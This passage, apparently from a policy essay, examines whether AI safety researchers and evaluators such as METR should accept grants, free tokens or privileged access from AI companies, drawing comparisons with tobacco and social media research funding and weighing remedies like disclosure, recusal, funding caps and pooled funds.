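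This evidence shows that the warnings were convenient for the companies, but not that they were insincere. Kayser-Bril himself thinks it more likely that executives noticed the message was working than that they planned it together. His account also fits warnings about job losses less well, because those concern ordinary workers in the near future and Amodei paired them with a proposal that could cost his own company money.

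Even if an AI company's warnings are sincere, it still has a stake in what researchers find. Tobacco companies wanted to hear that smoking was safe, whereas an AI company might welcome a finding that the danger is grave, provided that its own methods can deal with it. ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* similarly argues that companies have an incentive to prefer solutions that improve their finances. The fund also has an interest in this argument, because it exists to support researchers outside the companies.

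Sometimes the company's interest and the public's coincide. On the forum LessWrong, ceselder worried that AI companies would cut safety research first if investment dried up, and compared their funding of it to tobacco companies paying for cancer research (*ceselder's shortform*). Someone replied that tobacco companies would have wanted to make cigarettes harmless if they could. This is persuasive for faults that a company can fix. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount that when asbestos companies and ExxonMobil discovered harms they could not remedy without losing their profits, they kept the findings to themselves. By the same reasoning, an AI company has good reason to fund honest work on how to stop a model from deceiving its users, but much less reason to welcome a study concluding that nobody should build the next model.

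### Are disclosure and peer review enough?

Disclosure often fails in social media research because researchers do not report their industry ties. Of the 295 papers in the 2026 study, 227 carried a statement that the authors had no competing interests, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues found industry ties for 42% of those papers. None of the published papers disclosed an editor's ties.

One could answer that journals should enforce disclosure before anyone gives up on it. O'Connor and Callender call better disclosure an easy first step for philosophy, but probably not the last. Callender wrote in the comments that they were asking for transparency, "not disassociation", though he thought disassociation was warranted in special cases such as tobacco and public health.

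But a funding statement would not reveal everything readers need to know. In 2020 Meta and a group of academics studied how its platforms affected the US election. The team registered its plans in advance and cited this as proof that it had hidden nothing. It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which reduced the amount of such content during the study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say reviewers and editors could not take the measures into account because nobody had told them.

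Peer reviewers can also miss a bias that appears only when one compares several studies. In one internal study of well-being, Meta's researchers counted a benefit as statistically significant if its p-value (the probability of a result at least that large if there were no real effect) was below 0.1. The election team used a stricter test that corrected for the number of outcomes it had examined. It found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. The p-value was 0.015 before correction and 0.076 after, so the team reported no significant effect. The result would have counted as significant under the rule that Meta's researchers had applied to well-being. A reviewer who saw only the election study would have had no reason to object, because correcting for multiple outcomes is good practice.

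AI safety researchers often work without journals. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field in which people who expect human-level AI within a few years publish their own work online to keep pace with new models. No editor asks them about funding, so a journal ban would not affect them. Other researchers can check some of their claims quickly by repeating a test on the same model, which is easier than repeating a clinical trial. But they can do this only if the company gives them access to the model, and repeating a test does not show which other tests nobody ran.

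The same problem arises in philosophy, even though readers can examine an argument for themselves. Kumar accepts that a company-funded philosopher might choose convenient questions or dismiss a strong objection in a few sentences. He therefore supports mandatory disclosure, though he doubts that these conflicts of interest are significant.

### Would refusing the money do more good than harm?

A ban would hurt AI researchers more than refusing tobacco money hurt institutions, which mostly gave up a few papers and small grants. A lung specialist could study smokers without Philip Morris's permission, but researchers usually need the developer's help to examine a frontier model. Chesterman and Loy (2026) describe in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* how data, computing power and engineers have become concentrated in private laboratories, so universities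 struggle to examine or reproduce the leading systems.

Researchers can refuse a company's money and still ask for access to its models. But access gives the company leverage too. In the election project, Meta had to approve every experimental design, and the independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". Abdalla and Abdalla thought legislation could force companies to open their systems to academics with no ties to them. Without such a law, researchers who refuse all help from the companies may have little to study.

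Other funding is also scarce in some fields. O'Connor (2026) writes in *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money* that Anthropic is now offering $200 million to "funding-starved social sciences". Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that the US government spent $267 million on misinformation research in four years, while Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, though only part of Meta's budget would go on studying harm. AI research as a whole looks less dependent on companies. Gnewuch and colleagues found that 51% of the conference papers from 2018 to 2022 had public or non-profit funding and 10% had industry funding. They did not report figures for safety research, where the balance could be different.

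AI also has benefits, whereas the PLoS editors could say that cigarettes had no possible health benefit. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledged that most people think large technology companies have done more good than harm. *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (2025), an open letter to Dutch universities, draws less of a distinction. It lists AI products alongside tobacco and petroleum as harmful goods sold for profit, and calls on universities to reconsider direct financial ties with AI companies.

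A product's benefits weaken the case for shunning the company that makes it, but they don't make the company's research grants less likely to bias results. Drug companies save lives, but the trials they fund still tend to favour their drugs. Universities nevertheless seem to weigh the benefits. Urai (2026), in *Academic collaborations and public health*, notes that many justify working with fossil fuel companies if the research is linked to the energy transition, while many academics regard the tobacco industry's conflict with public health as irreconcilable. A university could defend AI company grants for safety research in much the same way as fossil fuel grants for energy transition research.

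Within AI safety, Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues that people should not work for the frontier companies. She criticises those who take a salary from AI developers while believing the technology has a substantial chance of killing everyone. A commenter who restated her view in *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye* leaned against it but thought she might be right. Elmore's argument is about jobs, but anyone who accepts it would presumably refuse the companies' grants too.

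The clearest defences of taking the money come from neighbouring fields. Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, commented on O'Connor and Callender's post that he was happy to disclose this work, but thought a norm against reviewing industry-connected papers would be "something else entirely". Kumar fears that disclosure rules will lead to such norms, and that philosophers will use them to punish colleagues who think well of AI. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, Tofel (2026) draws on his experience running the business side of the news organisation ProPublica. He argues that a newsroom that bans certain donors invites doubt about whether it can cover them fairly, and seems to endorse the donors it accepts. An AI safety institute that took money from one frontier company and refused it from another would have the same problem. Refusing money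 from every frontier company would avoid the appearance of endorsement, but critics might still call the institute hostile to the industry.

Kumar also asks why people who think AI companies are as harmful as tobacco companies would settle for disclosure. One possible answer is that a ban would also do harm. A researcher may think AI companies bias research just as badly, and still conclude that the public would be worse informed if outsiders could not study the models. In their 2025 paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that they are "not advocating an absolute firewall", because collaboration gives academics data they could not otherwise get and helps them turn their findings into policy.

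They propose safeguards instead. Journals would require independent ethical approval for companies' experiments on people, make authors, reviewers and editors disclose their ties to companies, and retract papers whose authors failed to do so. Editors would ask whether the company saw the results before it decided to go ahead with a collaboration. Governments would pay for more independent research, compel companies to share data, as the EU has begun to do under its Digital Services Act, and perhaps make them release internal studies after a set period. An international panel modelled on the one for climate change would review the evidence. Nearly all of this depends on legislators or journal editors, whereas an institute that distrusts a company's money can refuse it on its own.

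## Which AI money counts, and what rules short of refusal can do

An institute that wants to refuse AI company money first has to decide what counts. A grant from Anthropic clearly does, but free use of its models and a grant from a foundation whose donor owns Anthropic shares are less clear. A rule that is too narrow will let the money in by another route, though the institute may run out of funders if the rule is too broad.

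### Grants from the company

In July 2026 Anthropic committed $200 million for outside research on how society can prepare for AI's economic effects. *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (Anthropic, 2026) sets out five priorities: how firms bring AI into the workplace, retraining, income support for people who lose their jobs, ways to give workers a share of the gains, and public investment. Most projects will cost between $5 million and $30 million, so the fund will pay for roughly 7 to 40 of them. Anthropic won't directly fund anything under $1 million, and only universities, research institutes and experienced nonprofits may apply.

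Some questions on the list could have awkward answers for Anthropic. For example, Anthropic invites researchers to compare taxes on corporate profits, computing power and automation to find out which would help workers most. A company that wanted only flattering results would be unlikely to ask that. But all five priorities take the spread of AI as given and concern how to adapt to it. None of the suggested projects tests whether workers would be better off if companies released new models more slowly. Researchers may propose work outside the priorities, though Anthropic says it is more likely to fund work within them.

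The main risk is therefore distraction, as with Coca-Cola's research on inactivity, and the size of the grants adds to it. A team with $20 million for a field experiment will publish more and train more students than a critic with no grant, so industrial selection could operate even if Anthropic never asked anyone to change a word. O'Connor asked "at what cost?" of the $200 million in the subtitle of her September essay. Part of the answer is probably that some research goes undone because the money is elsewhere.

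Anthropic also wants grantees to share what they learn publicly at key milestones. This preference makes it harder to suppress a result, but it doesn't guarantee grantees the right to publish. A university thinking of applying should check whether the grant contract lets the company see drafts, delay publication or stop paying halfway through, because those terms matter more than the company's general statements about openness.

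### An undeclared funder

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%, compared with no more than 2% for earlier models. Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known.

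OpenAI also had access to a large part of the problems and solutions. Epoch kept some back for its own tests, and OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the rest. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He called the lack of openness a mistake and promised to tell future contributors from the start who was paying and who would see their work.

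Critics pointed out that a promise not to train on the problems left OpenAI free to use them in other ways, such as checking whether a new training method was working. Others doubted this was much of an advantage, since OpenAI could have hired mathematicians to write similar problems. Some critics did not object to a safety organisation taking a company's money as long as it disclosed the funding.

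Disclosure would have dealt with the mathematicians' complaint, because anyone who did not want to work for OpenAI could have declined. But it would not have made o3's score more trustworthy, which required problems that OpenAI had never seen. Epoch could have done both without refusing the money, so the FrontierMath case supports openness and secure test data more than it supports a ban.

### Free tokens and privileged access

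METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of the most advanced AI agents, refuses funding from AI companies and has never accepted any. It also "cannot accept donations made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". Its income comes from foundations, individual donors and the UK government's AI Security Institute, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office.

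But METR does accept in-kind support. Companies give it "significant free tokens", the units they use to bill for their models, and METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It also depends on the companies for access. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to meeting the financial condition. The operational condition is harder to meet, because the team can work inside Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it.

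In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) considers this enough to answer no. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

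METR's record counts against the idea that it goes easy on Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that was too small and loosely worded to provide much evidence about risk. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

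Anthropic widened METR's access five months after the May review, so METR evidently did not lose its role over the criticism in it. This is better evidence than a statement of good intentions. Still, outsiders cannot see what an evaluator decided not to write, and a company may tolerate criticism of its reasoning more readily than a finding that it should stop selling a model.

The terms of access can also limit what readers see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to tell readers where they rested on redacted material. Anthropic's reason may well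 be a good one for safety, but the redactions also protect the company's lead. Readers cannot check the redacted evidence and have to trust METR's judgement, which makes METR's independence more important.

OpenAI has given outside assessors less access. In November it signed agreements with four of them, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that they got less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

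More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, tried to set terms for such arrangements in an open letter that September, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter came from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation groups that one member, Transluce, founded and chairs. The signatories want companies to give evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees, to embed several evaluating organisations, and not to retaliate against unflattering findings. Companies could redact material only for a limited time and for listed reasons, including intellectual property and public safety.

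The signatories say evaluators should not be owned by a frontier AI company, have other significant business with one, or accept any payment that depends on their findings. Evaluators may still charge a company an ordinary fee, but the signatories want them to be confident that they will stay funded after a critical report. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) likewise argues that evaluators should be fairly paid for their work, as in larger and older industries.

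Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic conceded, when it announced the arrangement, that pooled or government funding would be better. A firm as large as Accenture can afford to lose the fee, while a small nonprofit might not be able to. But a consultancy may also hope to sell the same client other services, which the letter's condition about other business is meant to address.

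### Foundations and donors with AI shares

METR's rule bars donations from an AI company employee with a few shares but, as stated, not from an outside investor with many. This matters because some large donors to AI safety research have also invested in AI companies. When Anthropic announced its first investment round in May 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others. Tallinn is a main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Moskovitz behind the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, and Schmidt behind Schmidt Sciences. METR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences among its supporters. The 2021 announcement does not show what these donors hold today or whether they have given their shares away.

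*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up and support evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman mapped these links for the Forum's twelve member organisations and found that most belonged to one network of funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. He then asks whether anyone would trust the charity's evaluators if the companies were BP and Shell and the charity was called "Carboniferous Giving".

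Bak-Coleman borrows his standard from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. Before a risk assessment, METR's staff are to list every potential conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would have "materially less trust" in the result. He thinks the evaluators' funding fails this test. He expects the reply that some of the billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former AI company employees have sold theirs. He answers that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions, and that an overseer has to look independent as well as be independent.

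The comparison with tobacco front groups is only partly right. Philip Morris International chose its foundation's topic. Bak-Coleman maps opportunities for influence, but he does not show that any AI company chose what these charities would fund, or that a donor's shares changed an evaluator's findings.

Those opportunities could still be significant. Suppose a foundation holds $1 billion of shares in an AI company and gives an evaluator $5 million. If a damning report lowered the share price by 2%, the foundation would lose $20 million, four times its grant. For this to bias the report, the foundation would have to care more about its endowment than its purpose, and the evaluator would have to know that and respond to it. A foundation with shares in only one AI company might also gain from a report that damaged a rival. A foundation could remove the problem by selling its shares.

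It is also unclear which way the network's influence would push evaluators. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), METR's critics object to its staff's ties with both AI companies and effective altruism. Ties with AI companies might make an evaluator too lenient, while ties with effective altruism would more likely make it too quick to see catastrophe, since many effective altruists fear one. An outsider could reasonably worry about either, but the two worries do not together imply that evaluators will favour the companies.

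People involved in the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman by pointing him to AEF-1, its 19-page December 2025 standard for independent evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) replied that the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. This complaint is fair and easy to address. An evaluator could ask each large donor to declare any holding in a frontier AI company above some threshold, and publish the answers. A foundation's rules for its own employees, such as Coefficient Giving's ban on staff trading shares in companies on a restricted list, don't cover what its donors own.

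### What each remedy removes

The rules that stop short of refusal work on different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Hidden backing | Bias that readers cannot measure, and questions that nobody funded |
| Recusal | Personal ties of the people doing the work | The institution's dependence on a funder |
| Spending cap | Fear of losing any one funder | Interests that several funders share |
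| Pooled fund | A company's power to pick and pay its own evaluator | Interests that all the contributors share |
| Public money | The funder's commercial stake | Political pressure, and bias already in the field |

Disclosure is the least burdensome rule short of refusal, and the others depend on it, since nobody can recuse a colleague or cap a grant without knowing about the tie to the company. MIT (2025) tells its researchers that some conflicts must be eliminated, but that the university can often manage the rest if researchers disclose them fully and promptly.

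Recusal means that a person with a conflict of interest steps back from the work it affects. Under Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not directly cover that company but may write about the wider industry. Two American heart associations have a milder rule for the panels that write their guidelines. According to Bak-Coleman, a panellist with ties to a drug's maker, or to a competitor, may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations concerned.

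AEF-1 is weaker on this point. Its checklist question covers only evaluation staff who work for the company, or a direct competitor, while evaluating it, so somebody who left last month or has a job offer can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found in METR's own disclosures that one person on its November assessment had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. Even though METR disclosed this, many outsiders would probably trust the assessment a little less. He also found that Anthropic had invested in Goodfire, one of the firms OpenAI has chosen as its assessors. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose that stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI.

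Strict recusal can exclude well-qualified people in a small field. One of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been close-knit, and that people who have worked at frontier labs are well suited to judging their models. They are probably right about the expertise. An evaluator could keep much of it by letting people who recently left a lab advise on its models while someone else writes the conclusions.

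A funding cap limits the share of an institute's income that may come from one company. An institute with a budget of $10 million and a cap of 10% can lose any one company's support and still have at least $9 million. But ten AI companies could each give 10% and pay for everything, and all ten might withdraw over the same finding. A cap on the industry's total share would deal with this. Neither kind of cap would stop industrial selection, in which companies fund researchers whose methods already tend to produce results the companies like.

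In a pooled fund, companies pay into a common pot and somebody else decides who gets the money. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for frontier AI companies to finance independent assessments this way, with initial money from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In October 2023, the Forum announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million from its founders Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI and from several philanthropists.

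A pooled fund weakens the link between one company's fee and one evaluator's verdict. Its independence depends on who awards the grants. If the companies' own association picks the evaluators, the pool protects them from pressure by a single company but not by the industry as a whole. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body that would both accredit and fund evaluators, so that companies would no longer select their own. Contributions would also have to be compulsory or fixed for several years, because a company that can leave the pool at any time can still threaten to withdraw its money.

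Public funders have no commercial stake, but governments may want their national AI industry to win or may dislike evaluators for political reasons. According to Curi, some White House officials already regard the existing safety groups as too close to the companies, and the White House would rather the industry police itself. Public funders can also perpetuate an existing bias, as the agency in Holman and Bruner's model did. An AI safety funder that chose grantees by their publication record could end up favouring people who built that record on free tokens and early access.

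None of these rules, nor a refusal policy like METR's, gives an evaluator a right of access to an AI company. A company could still turn away staff from an institute with generous government funding. Gyges's objection would be much weaker if the law gave evaluators access that a company could not revoke, as bank supervisors have. Evaluators with that right could refuse free tokens and buy them with public or pooled funds.
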